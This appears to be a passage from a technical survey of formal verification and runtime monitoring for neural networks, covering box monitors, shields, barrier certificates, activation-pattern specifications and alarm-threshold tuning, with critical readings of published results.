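A verifier needs a description of the inputs its proof should cover, and nobody knows how to write one for camera images. A box monitor stores something close to it, a set that contains all the internal values the network produced on its training data. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) starts a proof from this set. The proof covers every image whose internal values lie in the set, and the monitor checks in operation whether the current image is one of them. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the guarantee depends on an assumption that something else has to check.

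Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial that Cheng's group invented its box monitor for this reason. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling independently had the same idea at about the same time.

### Proving a property of the last layers

The method was meant for networks that turn a camera image directly into driving information, such as the next point to steer towards. These networks can have millions of neurons, so the proof covers only the end of the network:

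1. Cut the network at a late layer. The first part turns an image into a fairly short list of values, and the second part turns that list into the output.
2. Run the training data through the first part and enclose the resulting values in a set, such as a box.
3. Use a verifier to prove that the second part turns no list in the set into an output with the risk property.
4. In operation, check that each new image's values lie in the set, and raise an alarm if they don't.

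The proof leaves out most of the network but is still sound, because an image can influence the output only through the values at the cut. If h is the part of the network before the cut and g is the part after it, the output for an image x is g(h(x)). The layer-abstraction lemma states that if g(v) is acceptable for every possible list of numbers v, then g(h(x)) is acceptable for every image x, since h(x) is itself a list of numbers. The same argument works for a smaller set of lists, as long as h(x) lies in it.

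The verifier also examines lists that no image could ever produce, so the proof can fail even for a safe network. A smaller set makes this less likely. Engineers could do without a monitor if they computed a set that contains h(x) for every conceivable image, but most conceivable images are nonsense. When Cheng and colleagues let every pixel take any value, the verifier always found counterexamples, and experts rejected them because they looked nothing like a road (some had no texture at all). A set built from training values excludes most of this nonsense, but h(x) for a new image may fall outside it, so the method needs a monitor.

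Suppose the layer at the cut has two neurons with values n₁ and n₂, the output is n₂ − n₁, and an output above 0.3 is undesired. Three training images produce the values (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.35). In the box around them, n₁ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and n₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The box contains the point (0.1, 0.6), where the output is 0.5, so the proof fails.

No training image came near that point, because the two neurons rise and fall together. The differences n₂ − n₁ were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. If the engineers also require n₂ − n₁ to stay between 0.05 and 0.1, the output can be at most 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

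But the monitor also becomes stricter. An image with the values (0.2, 0.4) lies in the box and has a harmless output of 0.2, yet the monitor now raises an alarm because the difference between the values is too large. The engineers could avoid this alarm by raising the upper limit on the difference to 0.3, and the proof would still hold.

In this example the recorded difference is the output, but in a real network several layers follow the cut, so the differences only help to bound the output. Cheng and colleagues found that boxes alone were commonly too loose for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron's value and the next one's in the layer. For 256 neurons this adds 255 ranges, far fewer than an octagon needs. It also captures less than an octagon, because the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary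 and two whose values vary together may not be adjacent.

The proof and the monitor must use the same set. If the engineers widen the monitor's box by a small buffer to avoid needless alarms, the verifier has to start from the wider box. A monitor that ignores a few out-of-range neurons, as the Gaussian monitor does, accepts values that a proof about the box does not cover.

### A classifier in place of a written condition

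The set described so far covers every kind of road in the training data. To prove that a car never steers far left when the road bends right, the verifier also needs information about which values belong to right-hand bends.

Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier for this, which they call an input property characteriser. People label each training image by whether the road bends right, and the classifier learns to predict the label from the values at the cut. The verifier then searches the set for a list of values that makes the characteriser output "right bend" and the network steer far left. If none exists, the property holds wherever the characteriser outputs "right bend".

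This claim extends to all right-hand bends only if the characteriser never misses one. Cheng and colleagues require it to be correct on all its training images and explicitly assume that it is correct on all others. The proof, which was meant to provide evidence about generalisation, therefore depends on how well a second network generalises.

A characteriser that mistakes a straight road for a bend doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier only examines more cases than necessary. But the proof doesn't cover bends that the characteriser misses. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it. (This γ is unrelated to the Hamming radius.) The claim then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaved safely on any training bends that the characteriser missed.

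This figure can overstate how much the proof covers. If 5 per cent of images show right-hand bends and the characteriser misses a tenth of them, γ is 0.5 per cent and the claim holds with a probability of 99.5 per cent. But the rule is only about right-hand bends, and the proof covers 90 per cent of those. Engineers should report the coverage on bends, measured on images the characteriser has not seen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the characteriser misses fewer than 1 per cent of bends, they would need to test it on 299 independent bends without a miss.

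We also can't assume that most misses are harmless, because the characteriser takes the network's own internal values as input. If faded lane markings cause the network to mistake a bend for a straight road, the values at the cut will probably resemble those of a straight road. The characteriser then misses the bend, the network steers wrongly, and the monitor raises no alarm because the values are familiar.

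*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a way to make such shared errors less likely. To prove that a car brakes for stop signs, engineers train a separate network, on a different data set, to recognise stop signs in the image itself. This network can also detect things that the driving network has discarded by its last layers. But the verifier must then start from the pixels and analyse both networks, which gives up the main advantage of the late cut.

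### The Audi network

Cheng and colleagues tried their method on a network from Audi that computes the next waypoint and orientation for an automated car. The network ran as a hot standby, ready to take over from the main system. The data came from different lanes of one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather. The last layers contained only ReLU functions and batch normalisation, which is a linear rescaling after training, so a mixed-integer solver could analyse them exactly.

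The solver proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, as long as the monitor raises no alarm. It could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on such a bend. The proved property is rather weak, since a car that drives straight on in a bend also leaves its lane. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the second proof failed mainly because of the network itself.

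Cheng and colleagues did not reach a proof for traffic in adjacent lanes, because the characteriser did little better than chance. They attribute this to the way a network with a large input and a small output gradually discards information the output doesn't need. If the waypoint doesn't depend on the car in the next lane, the last layers may contain no information about that car. This may be fine for a network that only has to follow its lane. If the waypoint is supposed to keep clear of other cars, the missing information is a bad sign, and they suggest looking for an actual failure with more data or manipulated images.

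The study shows that the method can work on an industrial network. It doesn't report γ or how often new images fell outside the set, so it doesn't show how often the guarantee would have applied during driving.

### What an alarm settles

If the car is on a right-hand bend, the characteriser recognises the bend and the monitor raises no alarm, the network cannot output a waypoint that would steer the car far left, barring a bug in the verifier or a rounding error. The waypoint may still be wrong in other ways.

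If the monitor raises an alarm, the proof no longer applies. The property may still hold for the new values, but nobody has tried to prove that it does.

Instead of relying on a proof, the car could run the characteriser while driving and reject any waypoint to the far left on a right-hand bend. This check takes little compute and also works outside the set. Like the proof, it fails when the characteriser misses the bend. With the check alone, engineers cannot know before release how often it will reject a waypoint, which matters if the car has no good alternative in the middle of a bend. The proof shows that this will never happen on familiar inputs, so a cautious manufacturer would use both.

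After an alarm, engineers can enlarge the set to include the new values and try to prove the property again. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to reuse most of the old proof, which contains a range for every neuron. If the values from the enlarged set fall within the old ranges at some later layer, the old proof remains valid from that layer onward.

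In their example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and interval propagation gives a neuron in the second layer a range from 0 to 12. A new observation extends the input range to 1.1. Interval propagation now gives an upper bound of 12.4, outside the old range, but an exact analysis of the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the later layers need no new proof.

Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that used a camera to follow a track. They let it drive, recorded the values that fell outside the box, and enlarged the box to include them. In four cases, the new proof took between 0.16 and 5.27 per cent of the original time. When they had also retrained the network slightly, it took between 4 and 38 per cent.

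Somebody should look at the image before adding its values to the set. If the image showed a lens covered in mud, the proof for the enlarged set would be just as valid, but the monitor would no longer raise an alarm for mud.

### Certified regions with a shield outside them

An alarm is of limited use to a robot that must act within a tenth of a second. A shield is a program that checks each action a network proposes and replaces any that would break a safety rule. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to find where a robot needs a shield.

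More than 250 networks were trained on each of two navigation tasks. The five best networks on the simpler task had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet for each of them a verifier found inputs on which it would behave unsafely. A shield prevented all collisions, but checking every action made the system 31 to 40 times slower. Most checks did not change the action, since the shield replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of them.

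Corsi and colleagues therefore divide the possible inputs into small regions. A quick sampling method sorts the regions into probably safe and unsafe ones, and a verifier then tries to prove that the probably safe ones are safe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions, which they merged into fewer, larger ones so that the robot could quickly check whether it was in one. The shield runs only in these unsafe regions. It was active 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and the system was 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. On the second task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times, but they skipped the verifier and relied on sampling alone, so the guarantee for that task is only probabilistic.

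Cheng's method cuts an existing network near its end. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) instead designs the network so that its last part is easy to verify. A large model takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons then selects the action from this list and the readings of safety sensors. The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. For example, when the three laser rays pointing ahead all measure 20 centimetres or less, the robot must not drive forward. The analysis covers every possible list from the large model, so the result holds even if the large model's output is wrong for the scene. The method also needs no characteriser, because "obstacle within 20 centimetres" is already a condition on the sensor readings.

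The analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes per task. In simulation, the shield removed all violations of the safety rules:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
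| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

The off-the-shelf model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced barely one action in a hundred. A safe replacement action may not be useful, and a robot can get stuck if it receives the wrong one at the wrong moment.

"Certified" also means less here than "proved". The sampling method is designed to ensure, with 99.99 per cent confidence, that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. But a robot does not spread its time evenly over that volume, so it could encounter unsafe inputs more than 0.5 per cent of the time, for example if they lie along walls and the robot often drives there.

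A physical robot collided in none of 18 runs with the shield and in 5 of 18 without it. It reached its goal in 61 per cent of runs either way. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent.

The handling of the laser readings is more worrying. When a ray returns no valid reading, the software fills in the maximum range of 3 metres, so a failed ray looks like open space. The software also forces all readings into the range that the analysis covered, so the robot never receives an input outside that range. It has no equivalent of the box monitor's alarm to show that something is wrong with the sensors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) instead recommend that every learned component have a written contract that lists its assumptions, including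 sensor quality, and that it report "unknown" when an observation is missing.

### Certificates checked during operation

The proofs so far concern single decisions, but a sequence of individually permitted actions can still lead a vehicle into a position it cannot escape. Control engineers rule this out with a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. A further condition ensures that the number cannot fall below zero as the system moves, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

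Engineers now often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, which they must then verify. Verifying it for all possible states is slow, and the system will visit only a tiny fraction of them. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the certificate while the system runs. At each step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short horizon. If this region touches an unsafe state, a verifier checks the certificate along the part of its zero boundary inside the region. If the check fails, a backup controller can take over.

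The guarantee depends on how far ahead each check extends. Suppose the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the backup controller needs h seconds to act. A check may take up to ε seconds, and its result must remain valid for another ε seconds until the next result arrives. Each check must therefore cover the next 2ε + h seconds. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a backup controller that needs 5 seconds, each check must cover 5.2 seconds.

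Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. Verifying the two smallest certificates in advance took 50 and 253 seconds. A certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons was still unverified after two hours, and one with 16 such layers was invalid. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead, compared with the satellite's control interval of 100 milliseconds.

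For the invalid certificate, the monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 simulated flights when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. In the other 142 flights, the satellite stayed where the invalid certificate was good enough. An engineer can thus use such a certificate, but a longer horizon makes the backup controller take over more often.

The guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so the average time isn't quite enough to establish it. Checks take longest near the certificate's boundary, where the satellite is in the most danger. The monitor also needs a correct model of how the satellite moves and how hard it can thrust.

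*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does without such a model. It uses certificates for systems with random disturbances. A certificate's value is at least 1 outside the safe region and should never rise on average. If that holds, a system with a starting value of 0.02 stays safe with a probability of at least 98 per cent. The simplest version of the monitor raises an alarm when the value reaches twenty times its starting level, here 0.4. If the certificate is valid, the chance of an alarm at any point during a run is at most 5 per cent.

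Cao and colleagues' version keeps a running score. Each rise in the certificate's value increases the score by an amount that depends on the recent trend, so a persistent rise counts for more than a brief one. Evaluating the certificates and updating the scores took 0.43 milliseconds per step on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model.

An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system. It does not predict an accident, and the system can drift towards danger without an alarm if the certificate's condition still appears to hold. Unlike a box monitor, this monitor can also raise a false alarm, when the certificate still fits the system, but engineers choose the maximum probability of a false alarm in advance.

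A certificate can also become invalid when the surroundings change, for example when somebody leaves a crate in a robot's path. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the certificate only inside a box drawn around the new obstacle. The method first recomputes the certificate's last layer by solving a linear programme. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. Finally, it verifies that the system can cross safely between the old certificate and the new one.

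The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles in each of four simulated tasks. Retraining everything usually did not succeed within two hours, and where it did, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. On one task with three new obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, while a shield used 573 seconds of computing time over 200 runs. The success rate was 97 per cent with the shield and 100 per cent with the repairs.

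The comparison favours repair because the obstacles stayed in place. Lv and colleagues accept that a shield suits obstacles that soon disappear. The first repair can also be slow, and for a pendulum it took more than 15 minutes. The old certificate does not cover the new obstacle, so the system has to stop or rely on a shield until the new proof is ready.

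## Using formal verification to examine generalisation itself

A proof that a network never steers a car far left on a right-hand bend rules out one bad output, but it doesn't show that the network handles new inputs correctly. Proofs about sets of slightly altered copies of known images, which researchers call balls, don't show this either.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows how little the balls around known images cover. In the 2021 verification competition, the questions about handwritten digits allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Any two images of the same digit differed by clearly more than that at some pixel. Even proofs for the balls around every training image would therefore not cover any new image.

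### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues instead describe the inputs by patterns of neuron activation inside the network. Each pattern specifies which neurons must be on and which must be off, and leaves the rest free. They use a verifier to try to prove that every possible input with a given pattern receives the same class, whereas a pattern monitor only records the patterns.

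A small network from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how such a proof can work:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

y₁ = c − d, y₂ = d − c

The network chooses class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂. In the pattern "a on, b off", b is 0, so c equals 0.5a, which is positive, and d is 0. This makes y₁ positive and y₂ negative, so the network chooses class 1. This holds for both (1, −1) and (1,000, −5,000), since the inputs with this pattern form a wedge that stretches to infinity.

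The pattern needs both neurons. If b may be on, the input (5.5, 4.5) gives a = 1, b = 10, c = 0 and d = 0.5, and the network chooses class 2. If a may be off, the two outputs can tie at 0. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern minimal when removing any one of its neurons makes the proof fail.

For a real network, Geng and colleagues find the patterns by counting. They run all the training images of one digit through the network and choose a share δ. A neuron joins the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least that share of the images, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share. A lower δ lets more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. Adding up their counts for the ten digits and 10,000 test images gives:

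| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that a network with four layers of 256 neurons answers "1" for every input that matches the pattern for 1. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84 per cent). Marabou also helped to prove that no input can match the patterns of two digits at once. With δ = 1, however, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that matched both patterns for any two digits they picked.

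This is a big improvement on balls, but the proof is about the network's answer, not what the image shows. The network also provably classifies random noise as "1" if the noise happens to match the pattern. The method assumes that a pattern marks a meaningful group of images, and the only evidence for this is that test images of other digits rarely match. Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it really defines what this network classifies as a 1. If the network has learned to classify sevens with a short top stroke as ones, those sevens may well match the pattern too.

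Patterns can also be combined with balls. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images that a network was known to misclassify after small changes, and used Marabou to check only the altered images that match the pattern. All seven passed with changes of up to 0.05, and six with changes of up to 0.3. The altered images that the network misclassifies still exist but don't match the pattern, so the result is useful only if a runtime monitor checks inputs against the pattern.

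The results for CIFAR-10 photographs are weaker. The network had 2,568 ReLU neurons, and no usable pattern existed at δ = 1. Each proof excluded only one of the nine wrong classes. With δ = 0.9, Marabou succeeded for six of seven photographs with changes of up to 0.012, and for three of seven with changes of up to 0.12. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger limit gives a region with 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, but each proof covers only the part of the region that matches the pattern. At the same δ, fewer than 8 per cent of the digit images matched, so these patterns may fit few new photographs.

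### Removing neurons the proof doesn't need

Most patterns found by counting are stricter than necessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, start with such a pattern, remove the constraint on one neuron, and run the verifier again. If the proof fails, they restore the constraint. They need to try each neuron only once, because removing other constraints later can only make the proof harder. The result is minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible, since trying the neurons in a different order can lead to a different pattern.

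| Network and class | Neurons in the pattern, before and after | Test inputs that match, before and after | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, class 0 | 102 → 31 | 81.4% → 95.3% | 10⁵ |
| Breast tumours, class 1 | 93 → 32 | 80.3% → 94.4% | 10⁵ |
| Digit 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% | 10⁸ |
| Digit 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% | 10⁶ |
| Digit 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% | 10⁹ |

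The starting figure for digit 1 is 70 per cent here and 84 per cent in the 2022 paper, although both use δ = 0.99 and the same kind of network. The reason isn't clear, but it doesn't affect the gains within the table.

The volumes are less impressive than they sound, because a digit image has 784 pixels and widening a region's range by just 2.7 per cent at every pixel multiplies its volume by 10⁹. The estimate is also rough, because it is made by changing one training image a pixel at a time until it no longer matches, then treating the resulting ranges as the sides of a box. The share of test images that match is a better measure.

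A looser pattern can also match more inputs that the network misclassifies. If the network labels an image of a 6 as a 0, that image may now match the pattern for 0, and the proof then guarantees the wrong answer. Engineers should count such cases before they accept a pattern that covers 99 per cent of a class.

Trying neurons one by one took 751 verifier runs for digit 0, each limited to five minutes. Freeing random groups of neurons took only 33 runs and left a pattern that matched 93.0 per cent of the test images. A third method uses manipulated images that fool the network. The pattern must exclude them all, so the method keeps every neuron whose state in any of them contradicts the pattern, and runs the verifier only at the end. This method is the quickest, but its pattern for digit 0 still had 618 neurons and matched only 81.3 per cent of the test images.

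Aircraft networks show more clearly how much can remain unproved. For one head-on encounter, Geng and colleagues examined the region of all positions where the advice is "weak left". Balls around three reference points covered 4 per cent of the region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26 per cent, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32 per cent.

For the image classifier VGG-19, with 8,192 neurons in the layers concerned, no verifier could complete the proof. Geng and colleagues instead estimated patterns for five classes from manipulated images alone, and on average about 40 per cent of a class's training images matched its pattern. None of the manipulated images in their test matched the pattern of the original class. This result is encouraging, but the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer, and an attacker who knew about the pattern would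 also try to preserve it.

### Rules from decision trees

A class may contain several groups of images that the network processes differently, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also learn rules with a decision tree, a chart of yes/no questions that a program builds from examples. The questions are about neurons, such as whether neuron 12 is on or whether neuron 7's value exceeds 0.7.

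*Prophecy* describes the 2025 version of the tool that their method became. The tool runs the training data through the network and records the values in a chosen layer. Engineers label each input with what they want to predict, for example the class or whether the network was right. The tool then learns a decision tree that predicts these labels from the recorded values. Each path through the tree whose training inputs all have the same label becomes a rule, and the number of those inputs is the rule's support.

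In a small digit network, one rule for correctly recognised fives was supported by 4,332 images. On new images it was always right and covered 78 per cent of the fives. A rule for twos was right 95 per cent of the time but covered only 18 per cent of them. The verifier Marabou proved the rule for fives in 15 seconds. For twos, it ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

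These proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules do. The tool draws one box around the pixel values of the training images that support a rule, and another around their values in the chosen layer. The verifier searches for counterexamples only inside both boxes. For example, the conditions of the rule for fives, which appear to concern the network's ten raw scores, require the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the score for 9 to be at most 2,664. Scores of 2,300 for 5 and 2,600 for 9 would satisfy both conditions, yet the network would answer "9". Anyone who relies on the proof in operation therefore has to check the boxes as well as the rule.

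If the first proof fails, the tool tries again with the layer's values fixed to those of a single training image. A proof at this stage shows almost nothing, because images with identical values in one layer always get the same output. If this attempt also fails, the tool fixes the pixels too, and then proves only that the network gives that image the output it was already known to give. Engineers should check which attempt succeeded before claiming a proof in a safety case.

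Rules can also shorten other proofs. To show that certain inputs never lead to a bad output, a verifier can first show that they all produce the same pattern in a middle layer, and then that this pattern leads to a good output. Engineers can reuse the second step for other sets of inputs.

The tool trains a tree on each of several layers to recognise correct and incorrect decisions. In operation, the trees vote on every new input without using proofs, and a tie counts as "uncertain".

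In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tested how well this vote finds errors. They measured the correlation between alarms and errors, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.31 on 29 small networks that process tables of figures for tasks such as judging credit risk. It was only 0.06 on a CIFAR-10 network with 80 per cent accuracy, where the vote caught 91 of 1,860 errors and raised 186 false alarms.

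The likely reason is that the network made few errors on its training data, so the trees had few examples of errors to learn from. When Pinconschi and colleagues gave the trees equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, the vote caught 74 per cent of the errors and the correlation rose to 0.50. But the vote also flagged 18 per cent of the correct decisions, so nearly half the alarms were false.

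SelfChecker, a tool that compares the values an input produces in several layers with those typical of each class, did better on this network. It caught 64 per cent of the errors and flagged 3 per cent of the correct decisions. The study also reports a good score for a third tool, DeepInfer, but that result is hard to trust because its tally contains 4,401 errors, while the network made only 1,955.

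The vote depends on rules transferring from the training data to new inputs, meaning that errors look the same inside the network on both. An early test on a large model gives little support for this. *Prophecy* reports rules for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on pictures of cars and trucks. Two rules, one for correct decisions and one for errors, were right every time on the training data. On the test images, the rule for correct decisions was right for 67.0 per cent of those it covered. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect decisions, or 67.1 per cent correct, so the rule was no better than assuming that every decision was correct. The rule for errors caught 4 of the 49 and raised 7 false alarms.

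### Choosing between models that disagree

The third use of a verifier needs neither patterns nor labels for the new inputs. Training begins with random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different networks. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2023 conference paper, uses these differences to choose a network for conditions that it hasn't been trained on. The method relies on the idea that good networks are all alike while each bad network is bad in a different way, which is adapted from the first line of *Anna Karenina*. If that is true, the networks whose outputs agree are probably the good ones.

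Engineers first state the domain, meaning the range that each input can take in the new conditions. For every pair of networks A and B, a verifier then looks for the largest disagreement anywhere in the domain:

D(A, B) = max |A(x) − B(x)| over all x in the domain

To find the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, Amir and colleagues join the networks into one that passes the same input to both, and use a verifier to check whether the outputs can differ by at least a given amount. Each check halves the range that remains to be searched. For example, if engineers know that the difference is at most 8, they check 4 first. If the outputs can differ by at least 4, they check 6 next, and if the outputs can't differ by that much, they check 5.

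Each network's disagreement score is the average of its largest disagreement with each of the other networks. Amir and colleagues discard the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate the scores for the rest, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar. The later rounds take almost no time, because the verifier has already compared every pair.

They tried this on four tasks, using only networks that performed well in the training conditions. They then tested all of these networks in the new conditions to find out which ones generalised.

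| Task | Training conditions | New conditions | Networks that did badly | Networks kept | Chance that a random choice contains no bad network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole) | Platform from −2.4 to 2.4 | Platform from −10 to 10 | 11 of 16 | 3 | 2% |
| Drive out of a valley (Mountain Car) | Goal nearby | Goal farther up, car starts by rolling away | 4 of 16 | 5 | 18% |
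| Set the sending rate for internet traffic (Aurora) | Starting rate 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity | Up to 8 times | 9 of 16 | 3 | 6% |
| Add the first two of ten numbers | Numbers from −10 to 10 | Numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 8% |

The method removed every bad network in all four tasks. The last column is calculated from the numbers of good and bad networks, and a random choice would have succeeded on all four tasks about once in 60,000 attempts. The agreement therefore carries information about generalisation, at least for small networks like these. The addition task was easier than it looks, because Amir and colleagues picked the five best and five worst of 50 networks and left out the 40 in between.

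The method also discarded good networks, including seven of the twelve in Mountain Car, though this matters little to someone who needs only one. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prove the surviving networks are safe. A network counted as "good" if it earned a high average reward in simulation, and such a network could still take a dangerous action on some input. In the addition task, the three survivors' average errors were between 5.6 and 9.2, but one was wrong by 84.8 on its worst test input. Averaging the three networks' outputs reduced the largest error to 35.6.

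Computing the disagreements exactly takes a lot of computation. Aurora required 24,000 verifier queries, 12 of which had not finished after 12 hours. Amir and colleagues therefore tested substitutes that need less computation. One follows the gradient towards inputs on which two networks differ more, but it can stop at a local peak and underestimate the largest disagreement. It found the verifier's value for only 56 of 120 pairs in Cartpole and 38 in Mountain Car. In both tasks, the selection then kept at least one bad network under each of the three rules tested for discarding networks. On Aurora, a multi-step version matched the verifier for 104 of 120 pairs, and the selection failed under only one of the three rules.

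They also tried taking the largest difference over 1,000 random inputs. This let bad networks through in Mountain Car and in one of two sets of Aurora networks, but it worked in the other tasks. A thousand inputs is a small sample, and these networks are quick to run, so engineers could test millions before resorting to a verifier. It would be useful to know how much of the verifier's advantage remains with samples that large.

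The weak point of the approach is its assumption that bad networks make different errors. Suppose that three of four networks share an error and differ from one another by at most 1, while the fourth is right and differs from each of them by 10. Each of the three scores (1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 4 and the fourth scores 10, so the method discards the only good network first. In Cartpole, the method kept the good networks even though the bad ones outnumbered them by more than two to one, presumably because the bad ones also disagreed among themselves.

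Networks trained on the same data are likely to share errors. If one network learns from the data to follow the median strip, as happened with the car that reached a bridge for the first time, sixteen networks trained on that data will probably learn the same thing, and all sixteen may agree on the wrong output at the bridge. The networks that Amir and colleagues compared differed only in the random numbers used in training. Using different training data or different designs should make shared errors less likely, but it cannot help with a condition that is missing from all the data.

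Good networks can also disagree. If a car can pass an obstacle safely on either side, a network that goes left and one that goes right disagree as much as two networks can, and the method penalises both. Amir and colleagues accept that the method suits only tasks with a single right answer. It also needs sensible limits for every input, so it is hard to apply to camera images.

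## Setting the alarm threshold and reducing false alarms

Comparing networks can help engineers choose one before release, but they need a monitor once it is in operation. They have to decide how unusual an input must be to raise an alarm. If the monitor's set of known values is too tight, ordinary inputs keep falling outside it, and a driver who gets an alarm every few seconds will soon ignore them all. Loosening the set reduces false alarms, but if it contains almost everything, the monitor will hardly ever raise an alarm.

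### Widening the set of known patterns

For a monitor that stores on-off patterns, the main setting is the Hamming radius. Cheng and colleagues choose it using labelled validation images. They start with a radius of 0 and count how many images raise an alarm and how many of those the network got wrong. They keep increasing the radius by 1 and recounting until an alarm is likely to coincide with an error. They don't say how likely is enough, so engineers have to decide.

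For their digit network, a wider radius reduced both the number of alarms and the share of errors caught:

| Hamming radius | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are on errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the share of images that raise an alarm, multiplied by the share of alarms that are on errors and divided by the network's error rate of 1.19 per cent.

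Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at radius 2 the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4 per cent of images, and that nearly a third of its alarms are on real errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors in 10,000 images. Increasing the radius from 0 to 1 removes 527 false alarms but makes the monitor miss 38 more errors, which is about 14 false alarms removed for each extra miss. Increasing it from 1 to 2 removes only 116 more false alarms and adds another 25 misses, or fewer than five false alarms removed for each. So radius 2 is too wide if missing an error is worse than five false alarms, and even radius 1 is too wide if it is worse than 14.

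The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign:

| Hamming radius | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.5% |

We can't work out the share of errors caught here, because with the network's published error rate of 3.27 per cent, the same calculation would have the monitor catching 102 per cent of the errors at radius 0. The error rate probably covers all 43 kinds of sign, and the alarm rates only some of the images. All eight percentages in the table fit a set of 240 images, with 79, 36, 17 and 11 alarms, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 were on errors. If that is right, widening the radius from 0 to 3 removed 66 of 71 false alarms and caught only two fewer errors, a much better trade-off than for the digits. But the share of alarms that were on errors at radius 3, 54.5 per cent,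 is based on only 11 alarms, and the true share could be anywhere from about 23 to 83 per cent.

These rates apply in operation only if the inputs resemble the validation images, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Engineers can also change how many neurons the monitor checks, and trying the combinations by hand soon becomes tedious. *Monitizer* (2024) presents a tool that includes 19 monitors and automatically searches for the settings that best meet the user's objective. The objective has to count missed detections as well as false alarms, or the search will favour a monitor that never raises an alarm.

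### Enlarging boxes

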